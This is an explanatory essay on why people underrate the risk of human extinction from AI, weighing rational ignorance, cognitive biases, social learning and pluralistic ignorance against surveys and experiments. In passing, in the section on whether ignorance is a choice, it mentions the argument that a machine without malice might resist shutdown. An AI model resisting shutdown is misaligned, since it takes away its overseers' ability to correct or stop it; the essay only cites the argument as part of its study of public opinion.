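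Employees of AI laboratories have more influence, but a selfish employee would still not give up a high salary to avoid a cost of $100. Such a person can admit the danger and keep the job, so they don't need a comforting belief. An employee with a conscience is more tempted by one, since 80,000 deaths on average are hard to live with. They might decide that the risk is negligible or, perhaps correctly, that a rival would build the same system anyway or that their own presence makes the company safer.

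Some of these employees don't play down the danger. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026). Most of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues did not dismiss it either, though their careers depend on AI. YouGov found that 43 percent of Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, against 41 percent of all Americans. This is only a rough test, because many people who have worked in the industry have no stake in AI, but it gives no sign that a technology salary makes people less concerned.

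In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that some utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs, because utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce. People with those values can accept the danger without being wrong about it, so more accurate estimates of the risk would not change their minds.

Mistakes have larger personal consequences for the few people at the top, so Caplan's theory predicts that they will examine the risk more carefully than their employees do, as Stalin did with physics. They may still go ahead, because a cost of $100,000 is small beside the fortune or power that a leading position in AI could bring. Even a leader who valued their own life at a billion dollars would face an average cost of only $10 million. Such a leader could be well informed and still reckless, so a campaign to correct false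 beliefs would not help.

### Beliefs that exaggerate the danger

People can exaggerate the risk with as little personal consequence as they can dismiss it. They may enjoy feeling that they have seen what others missed, or that they live at the most important moment in history. Some would disappoint friends who share their fear if they gave it up. Organizations that work on AI safety raise money because people think the danger is serious, so their staff may be as slow to question a high estimate of the risk as an AI laboratory's staff are to question a low one.

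The theory therefore can't predict whether the public will worry too much or too little without separate evidence about which belief people enjoy more. Without that evidence, a defender can explain any opinion by saying the person must have liked it, just as a defender of Downs can explain any amount of study as curiosity.

Caplan's favorite test of a belief is to offer a bet, because most people become less sure of themselves when they could lose money. An ordinary bet doesn't work for extinction, because the person who bet on it couldn't collect if they won. Instead, the doubter can pay first, and the worrier repays the money with interest if humanity survives to an agreed date. Someone who expects the world to end soon should welcome these terms, so a worrier who refuses them may be less certain than they sound. But the amounts would have to be large enough for a loss to matter, and a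 worrier who has no use for extra cash now might sensibly refuse.

### Party and ideology

If people choose their opinions about AI to suit their political side, those opinions should divide along political lines once the sides have taken positions. They hardly did in 2023, when 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 percent and 44 percent. In a poll later that month, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, as did 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

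Loyalty would explain why the 3-point gap between liberals and conservatives reversed and grew to 17 points in three years. Both sides could read the same warnings from researchers during that time, yet only liberals became more worried. But liberals and conservatives also differ in other ways that could explain the change.

Liberals may have less trust in the people responsible for AI. A Republican president has been in office since January 2025, and people who doubt that the government will control a dangerous technology have a sensible reason to worry more about it. Distrust of AI companies is a less likely cause of the gap, because Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, a share so large that it probably includes many conservatives.

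Liberals may also have come across AI, or news about it, more often. An older YouGov survey found that 63 percent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Even if using AI caused that entire 26-point difference, the share of frequent users would have to be about 65 points higher among liberals than among conservatives to produce the 17-point gap. Use of AI tools alone almost certainly can't explain the gap, but news might, since people can read a great deal about AI without using it.

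In Britain, NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more likely to see benefits in a range of uses of AI. They have no reason to be loyal to the Republican Party, so part of the American divide may come from broader political values. However, the research group Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. Its measure covered 16 concerns, ranging from discrimination to the suffering of AI systems, so it could miss a divide over extinction.

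The YouGov figures don't show whether people called themselves liberals before they began to worry about AI or only afterwards. Researchers could find out by interviewing the same people repeatedly, which would also show whether distrust or heavier news reading came before the worry.

A change of president would help to show whether liberals' worry about AI comes from party loyalty or from distrust of the president. If a Democrat took office and kept warning about AI, loyal liberals should stay worried, because their side still says there is a danger, while liberals who had worried mainly about who was in charge should relax a little.

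Cheering is harder to detect because nobody knows the right answer about extinction, so researchers can't pay people for giving it. They could instead pay people to correctly guess a related fact, such as the median estimate that AI researchers gave Grace and colleagues. If payment closed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' guesses, some of the difference in unpaid answers would probably be cheering. If the gap remained, the two sides would really have different beliefs about what experts think, and researchers could then give both sides the same article to read. If the gap came from differing exposure to news, we would expect their views to move closer together. If it came from loyalty, we would expect many people to reject whatever didn't suit their side.

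## The view that minds handle unprecedented dangers badly

Downs and Caplan explain what people know and believe by what they stand to gain or lose. Many psychologists would give a different explanation, because they doubt that most people ever work out what they would gain by learning about a danger. People judge threats by mental habits that work tolerably well for house fires and car crashes. These habits may fail for a threat that has never happened, so someone could ignore the risk of extinction even if they would benefit from looking into it.

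### Whether ignorance is a choice

Some political theorists make a similar complaint about Downs. Gibbons reports Jeffrey Friedman's argument that people who have never thought about the odds of their vote mattering can't have decided to stay uninformed because of those odds. Most people who don't register to vote give some reason other than these odds. Tom Hoffman adds that people mostly think about family and work, so they never decide to be ignorant of politics. On this view, their ignorance is radical and not a response to incentives.

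Gibbons replies that the theory doesn't need voters to know the odds. Downs defines a rational person as someone who ranks the available options and picks their favorite, for whatever reason. People who find politics stressful and watch football instead fit this definition, even if they have never thought about decisive votes.

Gibbons then suggests that people are rationally ignorant of some facts and radically ignorant of others. Someone who hears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic plan and doesn't follow it up has chosen not to know more. But most people have never heard of the academic debate over the Lockean proviso, a condition on when people may claim property, so they can't have chosen to ignore it. Lastly, he drops the assumption that a choice must be conscious. Psychologists widely accept that incentives affect what people notice and believe without their realizing it.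 A person may therefore be ignorant of something because knowing it would do them little good, even if they have no idea they are missing it.

The first two points are convincing, and both apply to AI. Many people have heard that AI might end humanity and looked no further. Far fewer know of the argument that a machine without malice might resist shutdown, and nobody can judge whether an argument is worth reading if they have never heard of it. The last point saves the theory but makes it harder to test. If people respond to incentives unconsciously, asking them what they were thinking can't show whether incentives kept them ignorant. Researchers would have to change the incentives and see whether people learn.

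Gibbons expects that paying people to pass a civics exam would reduce both kinds of ignorance, because they would learn from the offer that there is something to know and what it is worth. Other incentives are less obvious. A family choosing which state to live in has good reason to compare laws, but won't look up a law it has never heard of. Payment also doesn't help when the knowledge is too hard to acquire, just as a huge prize wouldn't turn most people into virtuoso drummers. People paid to learn about AI risk could easily find out what AI researchers said in a survey, but not the true size of the risk, which the researchers themselves disagree about.

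### Judging danger by what comes to mind

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes a study in which people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease, when disease kills about 16 times as many. In a follow-up study, people's errors closely matched what two newspapers chose to report.

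People on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when subsidies bring its price far below the expected payout. Robert Kates, who studied them in 1962, thought they couldn't picture a flood worse than the ones they remembered. Dams can increase the average yearly damage, because they stop the small floods and people then take fewer precautions. Yudkowsky suggests that people may likewise underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

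The flood studies are a serious problem for a theory based only on incentives. Homeowners bear most of the loss from a flood themselves, so they cannot free-ride on their neighbors. Unless they are counting on disaster relief, self-interest should lead them to buy the insurance.

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) reports an experiment on how people learn about rare events. Participants chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing. When people learned what the decks contained by drawing cards, 24 percent chose the safe deck. When they saw the odds on a chart, 72 percent did. Weber attributes the difference to people giving the most weight to recent draws, which usually do not include a rare bad card.

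Everyday life is like drawing from a deck in which the bad card, extinction, has never come up, and nobody would survive to remember it if it did. But people know about extinction from AI only through descriptions, and in this experiment the description made people more cautious. Weber also argues that statistics frighten people less than experience does, so people may consider a described risk when choosing between cards without feeling alarmed.

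People's estimates suggest they don't think extinction is especially unlikely. In surveys reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15 percent. The median in a survey of 80 specialists was 6 percent. These answers may depend heavily on wording, since only 3 percent of people in an older study expected extinction within a hundred years.

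Films may also have made extinction by machines easy to imagine. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* movies as if they were documentaries. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that experts worry more than the public about catastrophes too rare to learn from, while the public worries more about familiar ones. If Coleman and colleagues' figures are right, experts and the public give similar odds, so any difference must be in how they respond to those odds.

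### Large numbers and the loss of the future

Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups' average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people picture one exhausted bird and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. People respond weakly to numbers of human deaths too. In a study of drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised the amount people would pay only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

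This matters most for the argument that altruists should study existential risk, which works only if they multiply a tiny benefit by hundreds of millions of people. Someone who pictures a single victim won't do that multiplication, however kind they are.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted for surveys a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit about the value of humanity's future. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who chose the latter regard extinction as uniquely bad. In other versions, the researchers replaced people with zebras, replaced death with sterility,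 reminded participants about the long-term future, or told them that survivors' descendants would live in a utopia.

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who did |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

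Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and forget the future unless something reminds them of it. But the majority answer to the basic question is arithmetically correct for anyone who counts deaths alone. With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills only 1.6 billion more, so the first difference is greater.

Among people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of the 28 who answered the basic question found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may motivate these people. They could equally have learned it after joining a community that discusses Parfit's argument.

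Yudkowsky noticed that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris can discuss the end of humanity calmly. He called this only an anecdote, but surveys now give it some support. In 2024, Coleman and colleagues found that 27 percent of Americans thought extinction within a century would be neither good nor bad, and 7 percent thought it would be good.

Coleman and colleagues came closest to testing whether people weigh both how likely extinction is and how bad it would be. When they asked about extinction alone, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and the median respondent wanted to spend 11 percent of the world's income on reducing it. But when another group of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.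 The median American said the chance of extinction would have to be 30 percent before it deserved to come first.

The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. They asked one group how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority, then asked the same about human extinction. The comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but had no significant effect on how people divided resources between extinction and other issues. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most passed the practice questions, but their priorities stayed the same. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among people without the training.

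These results suggest that people don't set their priorities by multiplying probability by harm. But people may have good reasons for ranking extinction sixth, such as believing they owe more to those who are suffering now, or doubting that money would reduce the risk by much. The incentive view can also explain careless answers, because nobody loses anything by answering a survey badly.

### How much worry people have to spare

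Weber argues that worry makes people take precautions, and that they can only worry about so much at once, a limit she calls the "finite pool of worry". Researchers writing in Grist (2010) found that as unemployment rose in a Californian county, fewer residents named the environment as the most important policy issue. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber attributes a fall in concern about climate change in 2001 to the September 11 attacks, and another in 2008 to the financial crisis. The claim that fears of extinction distract people from AI's present harms relies on a similar idea.

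Covid-19 provided a better test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before, and on the fourth, their rating fell by a tiny amount. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets mentioning "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent to 0.064 percent.

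Weber then helped to test her own hypothesis with data from the United States, Italy and China. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people worried more about Covid-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Other evidence is less clear. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

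The limit therefore seems to apply mainly to attention. A new crisis can make people think about AI less often without making them less concerned about it, so steady concern in polls may hide large changes in attention. Attention still matters, because in experiments described by CU Boulder, people who had just focused on an environmental risk found it more frightening and more worth reducing.

Limited attention is compatible with Downs's theory, which also assumes that people have too little time to study everything. Downs and Weber disagree about how people use the time they have. Downs's theory predicts that they study whatever benefits them most, whereas Weber would expect them to attend to whatever frightens them at the moment.

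### Not wanting to know

People sometimes avoid information because it might upset them. Huntington's disease is an incurable brain disorder, and each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether they inherited it, but fewer than 20 percent of people who know they are at risk take the test, according to *Ethics in genetic counselling*. In *Experiences of predictive genetic testing in inherited motor neuron disease*, a participant called Jan asks, "Why do I want to know if there's a bomb going to go off?" Another, Aileen, is 70 or 80 percent convinced that she has the gene, and says the remaining doubt keeps her from depression.

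These people have an enormous personal stake in the answer, and the test takes far less effort than twenty hours of reading. But their refusal to take it fits the condition given earlier for one learner. They can't prevent the disease, so knowing brings them little practical benefit, and *U*, the private use or pleasure they get from knowing, can be negative. Gibbons likewise lists the wish to avoid stress as a reason for rational ignorance. He cites evidence that people will give up a chance to win money to avoid reading political views they oppose.

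For an ordinary citizen, bad news about AI may resemble a bad result from such a test. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 92 percent of Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction. They gave governments an average of 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0 on a 1-to-7 scale of who could reduce it meaningfully.

Distress changes one prediction of the incentive view. On Downs's reasoning, the size of a danger barely affects a selfish person's reason to study it. But if bad news is distressing, people who suspect that the danger is great have more reason to avoid information about it, unless they also learn of something they can do. Researchers could test this by offering people a free summary of the evidence on the dangers of AI and varying how alarming and how useful they expect it to be.

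### Dividing a budget among several risks

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked each participant to play the director of an organization with a hypothetical 100 million dollars to spend on preventing three independent disasters, any of which would end humanity. Participants were given all the relevant numbers, so a lack of information can't explain their mistakes.

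For each disaster, let *s* be the chance of surviving it if the organization spends nothing, *a* the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance, and *v* the share of the budget it receives. The chance of surviving that disaster is then *s* + *a* × *v*. Humanity has to survive all three, so the director should maximize the product of the three chances.

Because the chances multiply, a dollar does the most good where it raises a survival chance by the largest proportion. Raising one chance from 4 to 9 percent is better than raising another from 40 to 80 percent, because the first more than doubles the overall chance of survival and the second only doubles it. The director should therefore start with the disaster that has the lowest *s*/*a*. Funding it raises its ratio of survival chance to *a*. Once that ratio reaches the next disaster's, the director should fund both so that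 their ratios rise together, and continue this way until the budget runs out.

In a simpler case with two disasters, *a* is 40 percentage points for both, and the starting chances of survival are 40 and 56 percent. The best plan is to spend 70 million dollars on the first and 30 million on the second, which makes both chances 68 percent and the overall chance 46.2 percent. An even split is almost as good, at 45.6 percent. But if the starting chances were 10 and 55 percent, the director should spend everything on the first disaster. The overall chance would then be 27.5 percent, compared with 22.5 percent for an even split.

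In the first experiment, 783 Americans each solved six such problems. They correctly spent more on disasters where spending helped more. But they spread the budget too evenly and spent too little on the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. According to a simple model that Elga and colleagues fitted to the choices, participants gave the starting chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

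A second experiment, with 1,289 other participants, described the effects of spending as gains in survival instead of reductions in risk. Some also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival, which is close to telling them the answer. Neither change improved participants' choices. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labeled with the total risk that would remain, so nobody has to do the multiplication.

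The mistake may matter less in practice than in the experiment, which included disasters that humanity would probably not survive. Most estimates of real existential risks imply that survival is likely. If humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, and both respond equally to spending, a dollar does only about 4 percent more good when spent on the first. The experiment also begins after someone has decided to spend money on preventing extinction, so it can't explain why so few people make that decision.

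### People with large stakes and real power

If faulty mental habits cause the neglect, they should affect powerful people with large stakes as well as ordinary voters. On the incentive view, those powerful people should study the risk more carefully than others do.

Yudkowsky's chapter describes several cases of powerful people misjudging danger. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included two winners of the Nobel Prize in Economics, had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own. In 1998, markets moved in a way that was practically impossible according to the fund's model, which was based on past data, and the fund lost more than $500 million in one day. When Leo Szilard suggested that a nuclear chain reaction could power a weapon, the physicist Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate.

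Yudkowsky chose these cases because the people in them were wrong, so the cases can't show how often powerful people make such mistakes. The fund's founders had also studied risk for a living, so they had hardly neglected the subject. Their failure shows that expertise and money don't guarantee a good estimate of something unprecedented. Experiments with large rewards suggest the same about money. Caplan had to explain why payment rarely improves people's judgment in experiments, and Yudkowsky cites a study in China that offered participants the equivalent of three months' salary.

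Research on officials and executives is harder to interpret. Weber observes that government officials, like the public, have mostly worried less about climate change than climate scientists do. She thinks scientists worry more because they see the effects in places such as the Arctic and rely more on statistics. But the incentive view could also explain the difference, since scientists earn their living by knowing about the climate and politicians get little credit for preventing distant disasters. *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change* reports that Chinese executives feared Covid-19 more if they were in or near Wuhan, and that their fear faded within months. This fits Weber's view that worry follows experience, but the danger was also greater in Wuhan at first.

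Some of the people closest to AI technology are alarmed about it, including Hubinger at Anthropic. Their alarm counts against the strongest version of the psychological view, in which nobody can take an unprecedented danger seriously, but it doesn't show that they estimate the danger correctly. Yudkowsky warns against using psychology to settle such questions, because finding a bias in someone's thinking doesn't prove their conclusion wrong. People who ignore the risk of extinction from AI because they can't remember a similar event could still be right that the risk is small.

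Elga and colleagues want to repeat their experiments with policymakers. Researchers could also pay half of the policymakers according to how close they came to the best allocation. If the paid group did much better, it would seem more likely that the ordinary participants' mistakes came from a lack of effort. If both groups still gave too little to the deadliest risks, stronger incentives would probably not be enough to correct powerful people's decisions.

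## The view that people take their cue from everyone else's calm

Someone who can't judge a danger from experience can look at how worried other people are. This takes far less time than twenty hours of reading, and it often gives a better answer than the person would reach alone. But if everyone in a group is watching the others and hardly anyone has looked into the danger, the group can stay calm for no good reason.

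### When copying is sensible

Suppose 101 people each study a risk separately, and each has a 60 percent chance of judging correctly whether it is serious. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, so a newcomer does much better by following the majority than by relying on their own study of the risk. Now suppose only three people study it, and the other 98 adopt whatever most of those three conclude. Almost everyone will agree, but the majority will be right only about 65 percent of the time. A newcomer sees a large majority in both cases and may have no way to tell them apart.

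Psychologists use the term "social learning" for judging something by how others behave. Yoon and Yang (2026), in *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, cite evidence that people do this more when a question is difficult, when they lack confidence in their own judgment, and when finding out for themselves takes a lot of effort. All three conditions apply to the risk of extinction from AI.

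Social learning is compatible with rational ignorance, because the calm of friends and colleagues is the kind of free information that Downs expects voters to rely on. The two views differ over what would draw people's attention to AI. Hearing that the neighbors are worried gives people little more reason to study AI if self-interest alone guides them, but it should make them take the danger more seriously if they judge it by other people's reactions.

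People see what others do and say, but not what they think. When a lecturer asks a confused class for questions, each student may stay silent to avoid looking stupid, yet assume the others are silent because they understood. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where most members of a group privately think one thing but wrongly believe that most of the others think something else.

### The smoke-filled room

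Bibb Latané and John Darley studied this in a well-known 1968 experiment. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, they asked participants to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then released white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke thickened. Some participants were alone and others were in groups of three.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
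|---|---|
| One participant | 75% |
| Three participants | 38% |
| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

In one experiment, participants filled in forms alongside actors as the room filled with smoke. The actors shrugged and carried on with their forms. According to Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*, nine of the ten participants also kept working for the full six minutes. If three people each had a separate 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, at least one of them would do so 98 percent of the time, according to *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on why groups are slow to act in emergencies.

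People reported the smoke least often when they sat with the actors. Pluralistic ignorance fits this result better than diffusion of responsibility, because the actors' calm suggests that the smoke is harmless and that anyone who runs for help will look silly. Psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean that each person hopes somebody else will act, as each household on the dark lane hopes a neighbor will buy the lamp. But two people who have looked at the smoke and shrugged are clearly not going to report it, so the participant has nobody to leave the job to.

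There were only eight groups of three participants, so the 38 percent was three groups. Yudkowsky says in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that he has read several replications and that the effect is unmistakable. A bigger difficulty is that the participants were strangers with a few minutes to decide. People have had years to read about AI and discuss it with friends, which should make them less likely to misread one another.

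### Whether anything could serve as a fire alarm

Yudkowsky's essay uses the experiment to argue against waiting for a clear sign before preparing for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. He observes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He can't remember an alarm that went off because of a real fire, yet people leave the building when one rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and so nobody risks embarrassment by walking out.

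He then argues that no event will do the same for AI. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Skeptics can also dismiss any impressive result by saying the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thinks they were largely right to do this when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Finally, he says leading researchers expect to believe in AGI only when they can see how to build it themselves or can hold an intelligent conversation with it, and by then it would be too late to prepare.

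Readers of the essay suggested that people also obey fire alarms because schools drill them to do so from childhood. If training matters more than embarrassment, governments could create an alarm for AI by agreeing in advance how they will respond when a system passes a particular test, and then rehearsing that response.

Yudkowsky was right that people would not agree on a sign that AGI was close. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI has met many of the standards people once proposed, including winning at Go, creating art and driving cars, without convincing most people. The same page gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. AI systems have since reached that standard, and people still disagree. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post from 2026, adds that large advances now arrive so often that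 someone who only glances at the headlines may see only steady progress.

He was less accurate about who would be willing to sound alarmed. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep publishing articles against the fear of extinction until very near the end, and he thought people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid. But *The Problem* points out that the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Hinton has said that he would tell governments there is a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. Sandle reported that by late 2026, more than half of AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the most capable systems.

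Yudkowsky could reply that he allowed for this, since he wrote that respected scientists might join in and that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI arrives. So the alarm of 2026 is compatible with his essay whether or not AGI is close. But the alarm still weakens his explanation for inaction. Anyone who worries about AI today can point to Nobel laureates who agree with them, so fear of being the only one to panic should hold them back much less than it did in 2017.

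### The fear of looking foolish

Some people who work on AI policy believe the fear is still strong. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* by its president, Nate Soares. The essay describes a dinner at which Soares urged the other guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. Their boldest statements were about AI helping Iran produce nuclear material. The official answered that he worried more about AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, which he thought could start within three years.

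If Soares's account is right, the guests had hidden their views from someone who already shared them. He reports the same pattern among members of Congress, some of whom praised his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in private, while none would endorse it in public. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of an opinion and take it less seriously. If so, speakers who are cautious because they fear disbelief make it more likely.

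*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* argues that frank conversations in Washington go better than careful ones. The evidence comes from Soares, a campaigner who was promoting a book, and he admits that it is partly filtered. Most of the elected officials his team approached declined to comment, and he can't compare the conversations that took place with the ones officials refused to have. People have also suggested to him that politicians just tell him what their supporters want to hear.

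Other researchers do treat talk of extinction as disreputable. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted answering Grace's survey and called its questions "baseless speculation" in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A young researcher who heard this from a senior colleague might well keep quiet. But van Erven sincerely objected that the survey did not explain how AI would cause extinction, and many calm researchers may be just as sincere. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 percent of researchers named an existential threat as their greatest worry about AI. This is consistent with the 5 percent median that Grace and colleagues found, because people can take a risk seriously without worrying about it most. The low figure also suggests that much of the calm in the field is sincere.

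Gabriel Alfour, who started a campaign to brief politicians on extinction risk, thinks the fear of looking foolish gets too much attention. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he argues that most citizens and policymakers have never heard of the risk, and that AI policy organizations worry about respectability when they should be telling people about it. This is radical ignorance, which calls for informing people of the danger, rather than pluralistic ignorance, which calls for showing people who hide their worry that others share it.

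Research on other political subjects gives some support to the idea that fear of embarrassment keeps people quiet. *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* (Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues, 2025) found that people expect their political allies to judge them more harshly for changing their minds than the allies really do. *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this overestimate tends to make people hide their new views. Politicians may also misread the public, since a survey by the political scientist Leah Stokes and coauthors found that senior congressional staff systematically misjudge what their constituents think.

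No published survey seems to ask people both how worried they are about extinction from AI and how worried they think others are. Pluralistic ignorance can explain the public's calm only if people underestimate others' worry. We can't assume they do, because in experiments on the use of AI, people underestimated how positively others felt about the technology. People may therefore overestimate how much others dislike AI and still underestimate how many fear extinction.

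### The news as a cue

People also judge what matters by how much space the news gives it, an effect that communication researchers call agenda-setting. In 1968, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the presidential campaign. The voters' ranking had a correlation of about 0.97 with the amount of news coverage each issue received.

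Editors may cover what their readers already care about, which would also make coverage match readers' concerns. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in the early 1980s using television newscasts they had edited. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defenses came to rate defense as a more important problem, so coverage can change people's priorities.

Agenda-setting mainly concerns salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind. Someone who reads one article about extinction and twenty about new chatbots and share prices may be alarmed by the first, then conclude from the rest that editors aren't worried. The editors may be no better informed than the reader, because news organizations also watch one another to decide what is important.

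### A model of two parties and two issues

Yoon and Yang asked whether a society could neglect a serious problem even if the media played no part. They built a mathematical model with two equal groups, such as political parties, and two issues that compete for priority. Their main examples are climate change, which most people learn about from others, and the economy, which people experience through prices and wages.

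Each issue has a severity *I* between 0 and 1, which is the share of people who would be concerned if everyone learned about it alone. The weight that people place on others' opinions is *s*. If *X* is the share of others whom they see to be concerned, the level that concern in their party moves toward is

target = (1 − *s*) × *I* + *s* × *f*(*X*)

The function *f* describes conformity. It is an S-shaped curve that exaggerates majorities, so that when a little more than half of the others are concerned, the pull toward concern is stronger than their numbers alone would justify. Concern in a party, *C*, closes the gap gradually, at a speed set by a time *τ*:

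d*C*/d*t* = (target − *C*) / *τ*

People learn from the other party with a weight *ρ*, which runs from 0, when they ignore it, to 1, when they treat it like their own. For members of party 1, the concern they observe is

*X*₁ = (*C*₁ + *ρ* × *C*₂) / (1 + *ρ*)

Finally, let *H* be the average concern about climate change across both parties and *L* the average concern about the economy. The chance that society puts climate change first is

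*P* = exp(*H*/*σ*) / (exp(*H*/*σ*) + exp(*L*/*σ*))

A small *σ* means that even a slight lead in concern nearly always decides the matter.

In Yoon and Yang's main case, both issues have a severity of 0.75. The weight on others' opinions is 0.9 for climate change and 0.4 for the economy, *σ* is 0.25, and the parties ignore each other. At the start, 55 percent of one party and 45 percent of the other are concerned about climate change. The calculation here uses *f*(*X*) = *X*³ / (*X*³ + (1 − *X*)³), a common S-shaped curve, with Yoon and Yang's exponent of 3.

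For the party at 55 percent, *f* is about 0.65, so the target is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.65, or 66 percent, and concern rises. For the party at 45 percent, *f* is about 0.35 and the target is 39 percent, so concern falls. The gap widens until 97 percent of one party and 8 percent of the other are concerned. On the economy, people rely more on their own experience, and both parties settle at 85 percent.

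On average, 53 percent of the population is now concerned about climate change, but the chance that it comes first is only 22 percent. If nobody copied anyone, concern would be 75 percent for both issues, and climate change would have a 50 percent chance of coming first. The table shows how the result changes under the other conditions Yoon and Yang tried, using the same curve.

| Condition | Concern about climate change in each party | Chance that climate change comes first |
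|---|---|---|
| Main case | 97% and 8% | 22% |
| Weight on others' opinions falls to 0.6 | 90% and 90% | 55% |
| Parties learn from each other from the start (*ρ* = 0.2) | 97% and 97% | 62% |
| *ρ* rises to 0.2 after the parties have divided | 97% and 11% | 22% |
| *ρ* rises to 0.5 after the parties have divided | 97% and 97% | 62% |

Modest contact between the parties is enough to prevent the division but not to undo it. Yoon and Yang conclude that programs to bring the parties together may seem to fail for a long time and then suddenly succeed, once contact passes a threshold. With this curve, the threshold is a *ρ* of about 0.25.

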